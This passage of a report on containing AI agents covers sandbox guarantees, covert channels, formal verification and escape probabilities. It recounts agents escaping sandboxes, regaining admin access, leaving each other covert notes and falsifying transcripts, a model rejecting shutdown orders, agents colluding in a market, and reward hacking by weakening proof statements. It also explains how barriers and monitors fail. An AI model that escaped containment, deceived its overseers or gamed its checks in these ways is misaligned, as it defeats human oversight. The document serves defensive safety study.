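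Slow adoption may not last either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They list hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies among those with weak defences, and call governments' efforts to strengthen them underwhelming. They still prefer strengthening defences to imposing restrictions on AI companies, and expect such restrictions to gain a few months at most.

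Checks on institutions work best when an AI system seizes control, because people can recognise and reverse a seizure. They work less well when people delegate control to the system. If a hospital does this and is saving money and treating patients well, its auditors have nothing to report.

### Rules for groups of agents

Some researchers want to build new institutions for AI agents instead of relying on those built for people. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public set of rules that software enforces while the agents work. One part of the software checks the agents' visible actions for violations. Another moves offenders between states such as "active", "warning", "fined" and "suspended", each with its own restrictions, and lets them return after a period of good behaviour. The rules work the same way whatever model an agent runs on.

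The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that self-interested parties produce a good result. If an agent could gain Δ*u* by breaking a rule, a sanction *S* larger than Δ*u* makes obeying it the better choice.

That condition assumes the software catches every violation. If it catches only one in a hundred, the sanction has to be a hundred times larger, as with the earlier penalty for seizing machines. The sanction must also matter to the agent. Some agents in the July 2026 break-in ended their own runs to help the others, so the threat of suspension would hardly have deterred them.

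In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in a simulated market. Two AI agents ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. Earlier research had found that such agents often divide the market without being told to, each specialising in different products, which keeps prices high and hurts customers.

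The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. With enforced rules, it occurred in 5.6%, or five of the 90. An unenforced ban on collusion in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement.

That last result contrasts with Anthropic's sandbox tests, where describing the limits prevented most attempts to cross them. Agents in the sandbox could stop and report a problem, while agents in the market had to keep competing for profit, and colluding increased their profits. Written rules may work well when an agent is unsure what people want, but poorly when breaking them is the surest way to score well.

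The experiment is good evidence that enforcement can change how groups of agents behave, at least when violations are visible in public data. It is much weaker evidence about takeover. The market had only two firms, and the agents could only make choices about production, so they had no opportunity to attack the software that punished them. The sanction formula also covers only an agent that breaks the rules alone. A large group might gain by breaking them together, especially if it could disable the enforcement, which is the situation Christiano describes. An institution for AI agents therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the agents' incentives, such as keeping the enforcement software on machines they can't access.

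## What containment is and what it must guarantee

Containment limits what a system can reach, regardless of its goals. One example is keeping a market's enforcement software on machines that the trading agents can't access. The idea began with ordinary programs, long before there were AI agents.

### From leaking programs to AI systems

Suppose a firm rents out a program that calculates people's tax. A customer has to give the program her income, but she doesn't want the firm to learn it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run such a program and be sure it passed nothing on to its owner.

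Some leaks are obvious, such as a file the program saves where the firm can read it, but others are harder to spot. The firm has to see the bill, so the program could encode the customer's income in the amount it charges. It could also send a signal by varying how heavily it uses the computer, which another program could detect from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. He also pointed out that a customer who gets a wrong answer has evidence of it, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

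Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson found this "quite impractical", since even opening a file means calling the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call others, as long as each was either trusted or also confined. The same rule matters for AI agents, which often delegate. An agent without internet access isn't contained if it can give instructions to another agent that has access.

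Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. Blocking the known ones completely may also be impractical, so he suggested limiting how much information they can carry. For example, if the tax firm may charge only one of eight standard prices, the bill can reveal which of eight income bands the customer is in, but not her exact income.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a much more ambitious kind of confinement, in which people would develop AI systems inside a simulated world and let nothing out. He concluded that a "leakproof" simulation was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and what they see may influence what they do. He added that people would also have to keep information from leaking in, because a system that understood them could work out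 how to persuade them to release it. He still thought an imperfect version might let people study early systems fairly safely.

Today's language models don't meet Chalmers's condition, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. Hiding the details of a particular test is hard too, as AISI found when an agent recognised its disguised platform.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an Oracle AI, a system that affects the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design presents "considerable challenges".

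By 2016, Babcock and colleagues were treating containment as the engineering problem of how developers could safely test an AI system with roughly human abilities and unknown motives. Their container must stop the system from tampering with its surroundings and keep the testers' observations accurate. Lampson had been concerned only with information getting out.

### Five guarantees

Babcock and his co-authors listed six technical requirements for a container. A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, added a warning about people who get round barriers that are in their way. Put together, these come to five guarantees:

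1. The system has no unauthorised effects outside.
2. People can trust what they observe of it.
3. The system can't alter the barrier.
4. People can stop the system.
5. The system remains useful enough that people keep the barrier in place.

**Containment must prevent unauthorised effects.** A barrier can fail without anyone breaking it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error connected Claude to the real internet. Developers therefore have to check what a system can actually reach, as well as what they meant it to reach.

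Babcock and colleagues also required that experiments running at the same time be unable to communicate, and that a system have nowhere to store information from one test to the next. OpenAI's sandboxes met neither requirement in May 2026, when agents with separate tasks began leaving one another notes on a shared internal service. Checking each agent's sandbox separately could easily have missed the problem, which lay in a service that many agents used.

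**Trustworthy observation.** A system shouldn't directly control the records of its own behaviour. Babcock and colleagues also wanted tests to be reproducible, so that developers could add measuring tools, rerun the system on the same inputs and get the same result. This is much harder with an agent that uses live websites, which may change between runs.

Containment must prevent an agent from editing its own test record. Otherwise, even if the agent never escapes its sandbox, the developers might release a dangerous system because its record looked clean. When METR's investigators studied the July 2026 break-in, they found that agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts.

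**The system must not be able to alter the barrier.** An agent with administrator rights over the computer that enforces its limits can change those limits, so enforcement must run somewhere the agent can't access. Operators must also be able to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. This includes the firmware, the basic software built into a device, which can survive a disk wipe and a reinstall of everything else.

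OpenAI's agents regained administrator access on 19 July using material earlier agents had left behind. If operators clean up only part of a system, the next agent can continue from where the last one stopped.

Proper containment lets an operator stop a model without its cooperation, by ending the program from outside. The orders that Claude Opus 4.6 mostly rejected in the SysAdmin experiment were messages to the model, so they worked only if it complied.

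The science writer Brian Clegg thinks this should be fairly easy. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, quotes his suggestion that people could pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. He is right about a system that runs in one place, since even a very intelligent system can't run without electricity. But cutting the power doesn't help if copies are running elsewhere. Somebody also has to decide to do it, and OpenAI's staff decided against ending the run after the alert on 27 June.

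An automatic check, or tripwire, can shut a system down without waiting for a decision, for instance when the system opens a file outside its sandbox. Babcock and colleagues feared that false alarms would lead developers to ignore or disable tripwires. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a day and a tripwire wrongly stops one in a thousand. Staff will see about 300 false alarms a month. If one real breach also occurs each month, they could easily dismiss it as another false alarm.

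A container must be useful enough for researchers to do their work. If it is "only usable up to a point", in the words of the 2017 guidelines, a researcher might break something important for security to get past a limitation. For example, a developer in a disconnected data centre who needs a software update might connect a laptop to the internet for an afternoon.

A weaker barrier that people leave on can therefore protect them better than a stronger one they keep switching off. Suppose a barrier stops 99% of escape attempts but is off a tenth of the time. If attempts are equally likely at any time, it stops about 89% overall, which is less than a barrier that stops 95% and is always on. The gap would be larger if agents made more attempts when they noticed the barrier was off.

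### What each kind of barrier leaves open

| Barrier | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Files, programs and networks that the task doesn't need | Flaws in the sandbox's own software |
| Separate hardware | Interference with other work on the same machine | Network connections, and tampering with the separate machine |
| Physical disconnection | Direct access to the internet | False records, altered hardware, and people who carry data in and out |
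| Narrow output channel | Long or complicated messages | The influence of short answers on the people who read them |
| Minimal permissions | Credentials and powers that the job doesn't need | Misuse of those that it does need |
| Limits on copying weights | Copies of the model running elsewhere | Anything the original can do from where it is |

Software sandboxes are cheap and easy to combine with other tools, so developers rely on them heavily. Babcock and his co-authors searched public records of security flaws for the 2017 guidelines and found that every major product they checked had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that people could easily find, but saw no reason to expect the products to withstand a system cleverer than people. AI models can now help developers look for these flaws, but a contained model may find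 one that the developers missed.

Physical disconnection does only part of what a container has to do. A disconnected system could still falsify its test results or make lasting changes to its machine. Disconnection is also awkward for large AI models, which run on many connected computers at once. The specialised processors in those computers are another difficulty, because the software that operates them needs deep access to the hardware.

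Babcock and colleagues imagined a container around the AI's entire computation. With today's agents, the sandbox usually surrounds only the computer where the agent's commands run, while the model's weights are on the developer's servers. Even if one of these is perfectly secured, developers still have to secure the other, because the sandbox limits how the agent can misuse its tools and the server's defenses keep people from stealing the weights.

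Limiting how much data servers can send out makes a model's weights slow to copy, because the weights are so large. Suppose they take up 1,000 gigabytes. The six billion tokens that Anthropic's agents produced while rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would come to roughly 24 gigabytes of plain text. If the servers had been limited to sending out that much every two weeks, the agents could still have delivered everything they wrote, but copying out the weights would have taken about 19 months. Compression would shorten this, but the operators would probably still have time to notice.

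Because every barrier leaves some route open, Babcock and colleagues recommended several layers of different kinds, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. A sandbox and a physically separate machine are less likely to share a flaw than two sandboxes from the same supplier. The outer layers should also contain alarms, to alert the operators if an agent gets through the inner layer while another barrier still contains it.

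### An assistant that says yes or no, and one that installs software

An AI system that affects nothing outside its container is safe but useless. To make it useful, people have to open at least one channel, and that channel is a possible way out. The people who read the system's answers are also a channel, since they can do things that the system can't.

If a hospital assistant may only answer yes or no, each answer carries one bit of information, the smallest possible amount, but twenty answers can distinguish about a million messages. For systems that need the strictest containment, the 2017 guidelines therefore suggest asking only a few such questions and shuffling the answers.

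But an answer that carries little information can still have large effects. Suppose the hospital's security staff ask the assistant whether a new program is safe to run. If it wrongly answers yes and they trust it, they will let an entire unsafe program into the hospital because of a single bit. The risk depends on what people do with the answer. Asking whether a new alloy will bend without breaking would be much safer, because engineers can test a sample before anyone builds a surgical tool from it.

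An assistant that could write freely would have more scope to persuade its readers. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a contained AI in conversations with people acting as its gatekeepers. He talked some of them into letting him out, although they had money at stake, and other people later repeated the result. These were informal games between people, so we can't infer from them how often an AI system would persuade trained staff. They are still a good reason not to let one person decide on a release during a conversation with the system. The hospital could require approval from someone who hasn't talked to the system, just as the clerk who requests a payment can't approve it.

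Babcock and colleagues thought it helped that only a few people need to deal with a system under test, because developers can screen and train them. They also warned that a staff member might deliberately release a system out of ideological conviction, and that outsiders might spy on a laboratory with a working prototype. No barrier around the AI can fully protect against people who have legitimate access.

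Now suppose the hospital lets the assistant install software. This can save the technical staff a lot of work, but the assistant needs a source of programs and permission to change the hospital's machines. One program may contain millions of bits of instructions, and the computer will carry them out without a person reading them. Lampson's rule about calling other programs applies here. If the hospital doesn't also confine the installed programs, the assistant may be able to use them to do what it isn't allowed to do directly.

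The hospital could reduce the risk by keeping a list of approved programs on an internal server and letting the assistant install only those, in virtual machines that staff can delete. Anything else would need a person's approval. If the assistant makes 200 requests a day and the list covers 95% of them, someone has to examine ten, which is manageable. If the list covers only half, that person has to examine 100 a day and may start approving them unread, so a shorter, stricter list may give less protection.

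Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment, such as sandboxes and firewalls, takes about as much effort as adopting new software. Medium containment noticeably slows the work. Heavy containment, such as allowing only yes-or-no answers, severely limits what people can do with the system. They expected developers in a competitive field to accept medium containment but reject heavy containment, because anyone who adopted it would fall behind.

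In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for the AI research of the day. The July 2026 break-in is good evidence that this is no longer true, at least for tests of hacking skill. OpenAI's agents ran in sandboxes, which are a light measure, and some of them got out. But stronger sandboxes alone might not have been enough, because part of the failure was the slow response to the warnings.

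### Containing a system for a test or for good

Containment for a test has to hold only until the test ends. A few trained people can watch the system, stop it at any time and then reset the machines. Permanent containment is much harder because it has to hold through years of ordinary work, with many users and frequent requests for exceptions.

Suppose a container has a 0.1% chance of failing in any given week. The chance that it fails during a two-week test is only 0.2%, but over ten years it is about 41%. These figures assume that the weekly chance stays the same, but it will rise if the developers keep replacing the model inside with a more capable one and don't improve the container.

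A test can still do lasting damage if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. A system may behave well inside a container only because escape looks impossible. If developers relax the limits after a good result, they are relying on the system's motives, and the container was supposed to make that reliance unnecessary.

For this reason, the 2017 guidelines describe containment as "not a long-term solution for AI safety". It is meant to give developers a safe place to work on more lasting solutions, of which the guidelines name two. Value learning means designing a system to learn what people value and act on it. Corrigibility means designing a system to help its creators correct its faults, or at least not resist correction. A system with both wouldn't need a container, but developers are unlikely to get them right at the first attempt.

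The two kinds of work can conflict. A system needs a great deal of information about people to learn what they value, and the same information could help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues thought some information might be sufficient for value learning but of little use for manipulation, though they didn't identify any.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about superintelligent systems. According to *Superintelligence 20*, another guide from the reading group, he sees limits on capability as a short-term measure, because people will eventually want to choose what AI systems are motivated to do. The limits supplement that work and can't replace it.

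*Superintelligence 13* gives another reason for this view. Containing one superintelligence doesn't stop a less careful developer from building an uncontained one, which could then overtake the first. On this argument, containment, like slowing down AI research, gives people time but doesn't solve the problem. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic. A contained system might be almost as useful as one that shared people's goals, or it might at least help them reach a more stable situation.

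The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, thinks that shaping an AI system's motives may be easier than Bostrom supposes. He finds it hard to see what would prevent developers from getting a system that can understand human morality to follow it. The July 2026 agents count against this, because many of them understood the limit and crossed it anyway. Until developers can reliably get systems to follow the rules they understand, they need barriers that work on a system that knowingly breaks them. The wider field of AI control aims for acceptable outcomes even if a system's aims are bad.

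Bostrom's argument is strongest for a superintelligence, where a single escape might be irreversible, and weaker for the agents that companies use today. Organisations keep spending limits and separate approvals even for employees they have trusted for decades, and they could do the same with AI agents as long as they can detect and repair failures. Better motives would also help, because agents would make fewer attempts to get past the barriers.

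## Whether containment can be proved to hold

Developers usually test a barrier by attacking it and fixing the flaws they find. Testing can't show that no flaws remain, and an agent inside may be better at finding them than the developers were. A mathematical proof that the barrier holds would be much more reassuring. But in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because of a limit on what any computer can work out. A later version appeared in a journal in 2021, and the paper's title is now a common shorthand for the view that containment is hopeless.

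### The halting problem

A program that adds up a column of figures stops after the last figure, but a program that counts upwards until it reaches the largest whole number runs forever, because there is no largest whole number. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop on that input.

Running a program doesn't always settle whether it will stop, because a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow. For example, someone could write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Nobody knew whether that program would ever stop until November 2026, when the proof by Alpöge and Claude showed that it won't.

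Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. To see why, suppose that a program called H always gives the right answer. We could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

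When D is given its own text as input, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and it stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker can always decide, in a finite time, whether a program will harm people.
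2. Take any program, T, which can't hurt anyone because it runs in isolation.
3. Write a new program that runs T and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore tells us whether T stops. No procedure can do this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

A program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and cause harm only if it finds one. To determine whether that program is dangerous, a checker would have to settle the hypothesis.

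Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system could simulate any other program and could do at least one harmful thing. They count a system as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the impossible checker, so they conclude that nobody can compute how to contain the system.

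Busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, illustrate the practical difficulty of proving whether a program will stop. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 candidate programs with only five internal states ran forever, but they had not proved it. A superintelligent program would be vastly more complicated. But in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof. No procedure can settle every size of busy beaver, but people can still settle particular cases, including some that had gone unsolved for decades.

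### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem is correct, but its proof doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. The program in step 3 could be very stupid, and the same argument shows that no procedure can identify every harmful phone app. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without that guarantee, but they doubt that this practical kind of safety would extend to a superintelligence. They may be right, though this doesn't follow from computability theory.

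The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a developer needs to be right only about the programs she allows to run. She can refuse any that she can't prove safe. A container that blocked everything would protect people perfectly, yet it would fail by the paper's definition because it would also stop harmless programs.

A less extreme checker can be useful as well as safe. Suppose a hospital has a machine that dispenses a drug, and harm means giving more than 10 milligrams in one dose. The checker reads each program before it runs and approves it only if every command to dispense the drug comes with a test that blocks doses above 10 milligrams.

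| Program | Would it give too large a dose? | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up last month's drug costs | No | Pass |
| Calculates a dose and gives it only if it is 10 mg or less | No | Pass |
| Gives an untested dose from a formula that never exceeds 8 mg | No | Reject |
| Searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, then gives 50 mg | No, because the search never ends | Reject |
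| Gives 50 mg immediately | Yes | Reject |

The checker rejects two harmless programs but never passes a harmful one. This is consistent with Turing's result because the checker only looks for a pattern in the program's text, which takes a finite time, and doesn't predict what the program will do. The mistaken rejections are somewhat inconvenient for the hospital, but a programmer could get the third program accepted by adding the missing test.

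The hospital could also build the limit into the dispensing machine, so that the machine rejects any request for more than 10 milligrams, whichever program sends it. This would be a form of containment, and the hospital would not have to inspect the programs at all. A proof that the limit works would cover every program that might send a request, including one that rewrites itself every night, because the proof would depend only on the machine.

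Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They say that formal verification, which proves properties of programs, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. To help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, a superintelligence would need unrestricted programs and information about the whole world.

A limit on outputs, though, does not restrict what a system calculates. The serious problem is that a dose limit prevents only one kind of harm. A machine that obeys the limit might still give a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. If a system advises governments on epidemics, the harm depends on what people do with its advice, and nobody knows how to express that as a simple test. Even with a perfect halting checker, which Turing proved impossible, someone would still have to define harm before the checker could look for it.

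### The demand for complete safety

Yampolskiy, who co-wrote both containment papers with Babcock, thinks the burden of proof lies with those who believe control is possible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he says he knows of no rigorous argument that people could control a highly capable AI system, even in principle. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he is concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects people to face it eventually and to get only one chance.

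He also points out that, in practice, safety and security are hard to measure even in ordinary software, despite years of research. He concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for AI that is 100% safe, and that safer AI isn't enough when the possible result is human extinction.

This is a good reason not to stake everything on one proof, but it is less helpful as a standard for deciding what to build. A barrier that reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would be well worth having, even though it would fall short of complete safety. Most systems that people need to contain today are also far from Yampolskiy's worst case. His practical point is harder to dismiss, since an operating system is enormously more complicated than noughts and crosses. People can find out how much real software is verifiable only by trying to verify it.

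### What machine-checked proofs have established

To verify a program formally, people write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. They also need a mathematical model of how the program runs. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone tests.

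The best-known example relevant to containment is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls what each may use. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that, for every input, the code does exactly what its specification requires (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the cost of that proof at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. At that rate, a proof for a million lines of code would take roughly 2,300 person-years, and nobody would have paid to verify most software this way.

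AI has since greatly reduced the work needed to produce such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The work took a few weeks. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof, about 5,000 times as many as seL4 needed, although length is a poor measure of how much a proof establishes.

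The guarantee for the "123 verified libraries" is limited to particular test programs and input sizes. The libraries came with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude analyzed 239 of these programs in their compiled form, the instructions that a processor runs. Claude proved that each would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

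The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no one could ever test them all. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and one type of processor. They don't cover parts of a library that the tests never use, and they don't show that a library gives the right answers. A program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy the same specification. The proofs rule out an important class of flaws in containment, but a file server that never crashes might still send a confidential file to anyone who asked.

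Google DeepMind verified parts of the software behind Signal, a private messaging service (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The proofs apply to the unmodified code and cover properties such as authentication, which means that people are communicating with whom they think they are. These properties are closer to what users care about than the absence of crashes, and proving them required a much richer specification.

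### Where a proved barrier can still fail

A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Even if a hospital had a perfect proof for the software that contains its AI assistant, containment could fail in several ways.

**The specification could be wrong.** Someone might set the dose limit at 100 milligrams instead of 10, and the proof would then guarantee that the machine enforces the wrong limit. A more subtle error is to assume something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe how researchers asked an AI model to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model's translation required *x* to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, someone could prove that a barrier stops every attack by assuming, without noticing,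 that no attack ever happens.

The mathematical description of the program could also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to write one for Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced a description from a well-known research paper. It passed every formal check but had little to do with how Etcd worked. Across leading AI models, such descriptions had almost perfect syntax but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. Proving things about compiled programs reduces this problem because the proof applies directly to the instructions that run.

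**Unverified software** is another weak point. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing a program that had a correctness proof in Lean. Over 105 million runs, the tester found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. At least one was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked, and also that a system is no safer than the unproved software it depends on.

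A container includes its connections as well as its code. A proof about the sandbox's software would have prevented the configuration error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests only if it had also covered the configuration.

Hardware can fail too. Proofs about software normally assume that memory returns what the program stored there and that the processor follows its instructions, but a damaged chip may do neither. People can verify a chip's design, but a proof can't show that every chip left the factory without a defect.

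Finally, a proof can't rule out bad decisions by the people authorized to change the containment rules. Hospital administrators need some way to change the dose limit when doctors start using a new drug. Anyone with that authority can also change it by mistake, under pressure or because the assistant has persuaded them. A proof could guarantee that two people must approve each change, but it couldn't guarantee that they will consider the change carefully.

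Even a perfect proof of a container's software would not prevent failures caused by configuration, hardware or people. If, for example, software flaws cause 60% of failures, removing every flaw would still leave the other 40%.

### Provably safe systems

Some researchers want to make proof the basis of AI safety in general. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed safety requirements. The same rule would apply to physical equipment, so a drone would not fly and a machine for making DNA would not start without a proof that the action was allowed. People would write the requirements with help from AI, and AI systems would write the programs and proofs.

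The main attraction of proofs is that people wouldn't have to trust the AI system that wrote them. The system couldn't prove something false, however intelligent it was, and a simple, cheap device could check its work. Tegmark and Omohundro call such proofs the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems as capable as people.

The plan's proponents don't expect the programs with proofs to be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. This is the most speculative part of the plan. Companies still sell neural networks, so for now the approach is much more useful for the software and equipment around a model than for the model itself.

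Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for proving that a particular response came from a particular model. The method could expose a company that secretly substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who altered the response on its way to the user. It doesn't prove that acting on the response is safe.

A broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system's behaviour meets the specification in that model. The result might be an upper limit on the probability of harm, which is a more realistic aim than complete safety. But the limit is only as reliable as the model of the world. A good model may be possible for a dispensing machine, but a model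 for an AI system that advises a government would have to predict how millions of people would react.

Even specifications that seem simple can fail to rule out what they are meant to prevent. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a computer that met this specification perfectly could still admit the bookkeeping agent if it used the finance director's credential. A better specification would define who may use each credential and for what, but it is harder to write and requires a reliable way to tell who is using a credential.

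Keles thinks some software is much more suitable for proof than other software. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job, and a user interface to the car's seat, since no formula defines the right seat. Many barriers are more like the engine because they have precise requirements, such as "this machine sends nothing to any address outside this list". Containment is therefore a better target for proof than the good behaviour of the system inside, since a requirement like "this assistant never gives harmful advice" is not precise.

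The programme also needs cooperation, because Tegmark and Omohundro want every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to enforce the same rules. They compare this to the way regulators require evidence before a company can sell a drug. Until such rules exist, a developer who accepts only proved software may fall behind one who doesn't, as may a developer who uses heavy containment. But a hospital or an AI company can verify the barriers it relies on most without waiting for a worldwide system.

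### What cheaper proofs change

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes something up, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify, so a bad proof is very unlikely to get through. A developer could have an untrusted model prove that her barrier works, as long as the model had no control over the specification or the checker.

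The condition matters because a model may earn its reward more easily by changing what it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. This would be reward hacking, and the result would look like a success. They cite one agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean passed the computer's checks 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI judges checking for bad program specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

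The checker also deserves more suspicion when AI writes the proofs. A human mathematician would be unlikely to stumble on an obscure bug in Lean that made a false theorem look true, but an AI system that tried millions of approaches might find one and use it. Keles reports that people now discuss this possibility when new Lean proofs appear and routinely validate the proofs with a separate tool.

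In DeepMind's Signal project, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the checker accepted proofs only of the approved statements. Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need about six and a half working weeks to review the 26,000 lines, and more than 30 years to review the full proof. It is therefore feasible to check the specifications and descriptions, which need human judgement, as long as someone with the right expertise does it.

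Getting experts to review a specification may become harder as proofs become easier to produce. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. When seL4's developers spent 20 person-years on a proof, their reputations depended on whether the specification was worth proving, and other experts examined it closely. An AI system can now produce a proof for a specification that nobody has read. A hospital that buys a "verified" barrier should ask to see what the developers proved and what they assumed, and find an independent expert to judge whether both match the hospital's actual computers.

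## How strong containment must be against many capable agents

The more agents a company runs, the lower the chance of escape in each run has to be. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations behind the July 2026 break-in. At that scale, a sandbox that held 9,999 of every 10,000 agents would still let some escape.

### What 30,000 runs require

Suppose each run ends in an escape with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one escape in *N* runs is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In a hypothetical case where *p* is 1 in 10,000 and a company carries out 30,000 runs, that chance is about 95%. To keep it below 1% over the same number of runs, *p* has to be no higher than about 1 in 3 million.

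The probability *p* combines how often agents try to escape with how often an attempt works. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, once testers had explained the limits, the latest models tried to reach outside the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. At 2%, a barrier could let through one attempt in 60,000 and still meet the target. If every agent tried, it could let through only one in 3 million. Alignment therefore makes containment much easier, but a developer who counts on this is again relying on the agents' motives.

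Runs in copies of the same sandbox aren't independent. Suppose instead that the sandbox has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that every agent would find. The chance of any escape is then only 1 in 10,000, but if the flaw exists, all 30,000 agents escape. The average number of escapes is three in both cases. When agents share what they find, it becomes more likely that either many escape or none do, because hundreds can use a single discovery, as happened in July.

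Rates this low are also very hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 attempt in 3 million succeeds, testers would need about 9 million attempts with no escapes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168 per run in a recent hacking test. At that price, 9 million attempts would cost about $1.5 billion, and the result would apply only to that model.

### Layers that fail together

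Developers can reach low failure rates more easily by combining several weaker barriers. If three layers each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million runs. That leaves about a 3% chance of an escape in 30,000 runs, and a fourth layer would lower it to 0.03%. Each layer is also much easier to test, because testers need only about 300 attempts without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time.

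Now suppose that in one run out of a thousand, a single flaw opens all three layers. Together they then fail only about ten times less often than one layer alone, and an escape is almost certain over 30,000 runs. A fourth layer with the same flaw would not help, and testing each layer separately would not reveal that they can fail together.

Layers can share a flaw if they use the same login system, software or administrator account. After the break-in, OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that designers should expect agents to attack those controls. Its new design limits network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding group of machines. These limits count as two layers only if no single stolen credential could change both.

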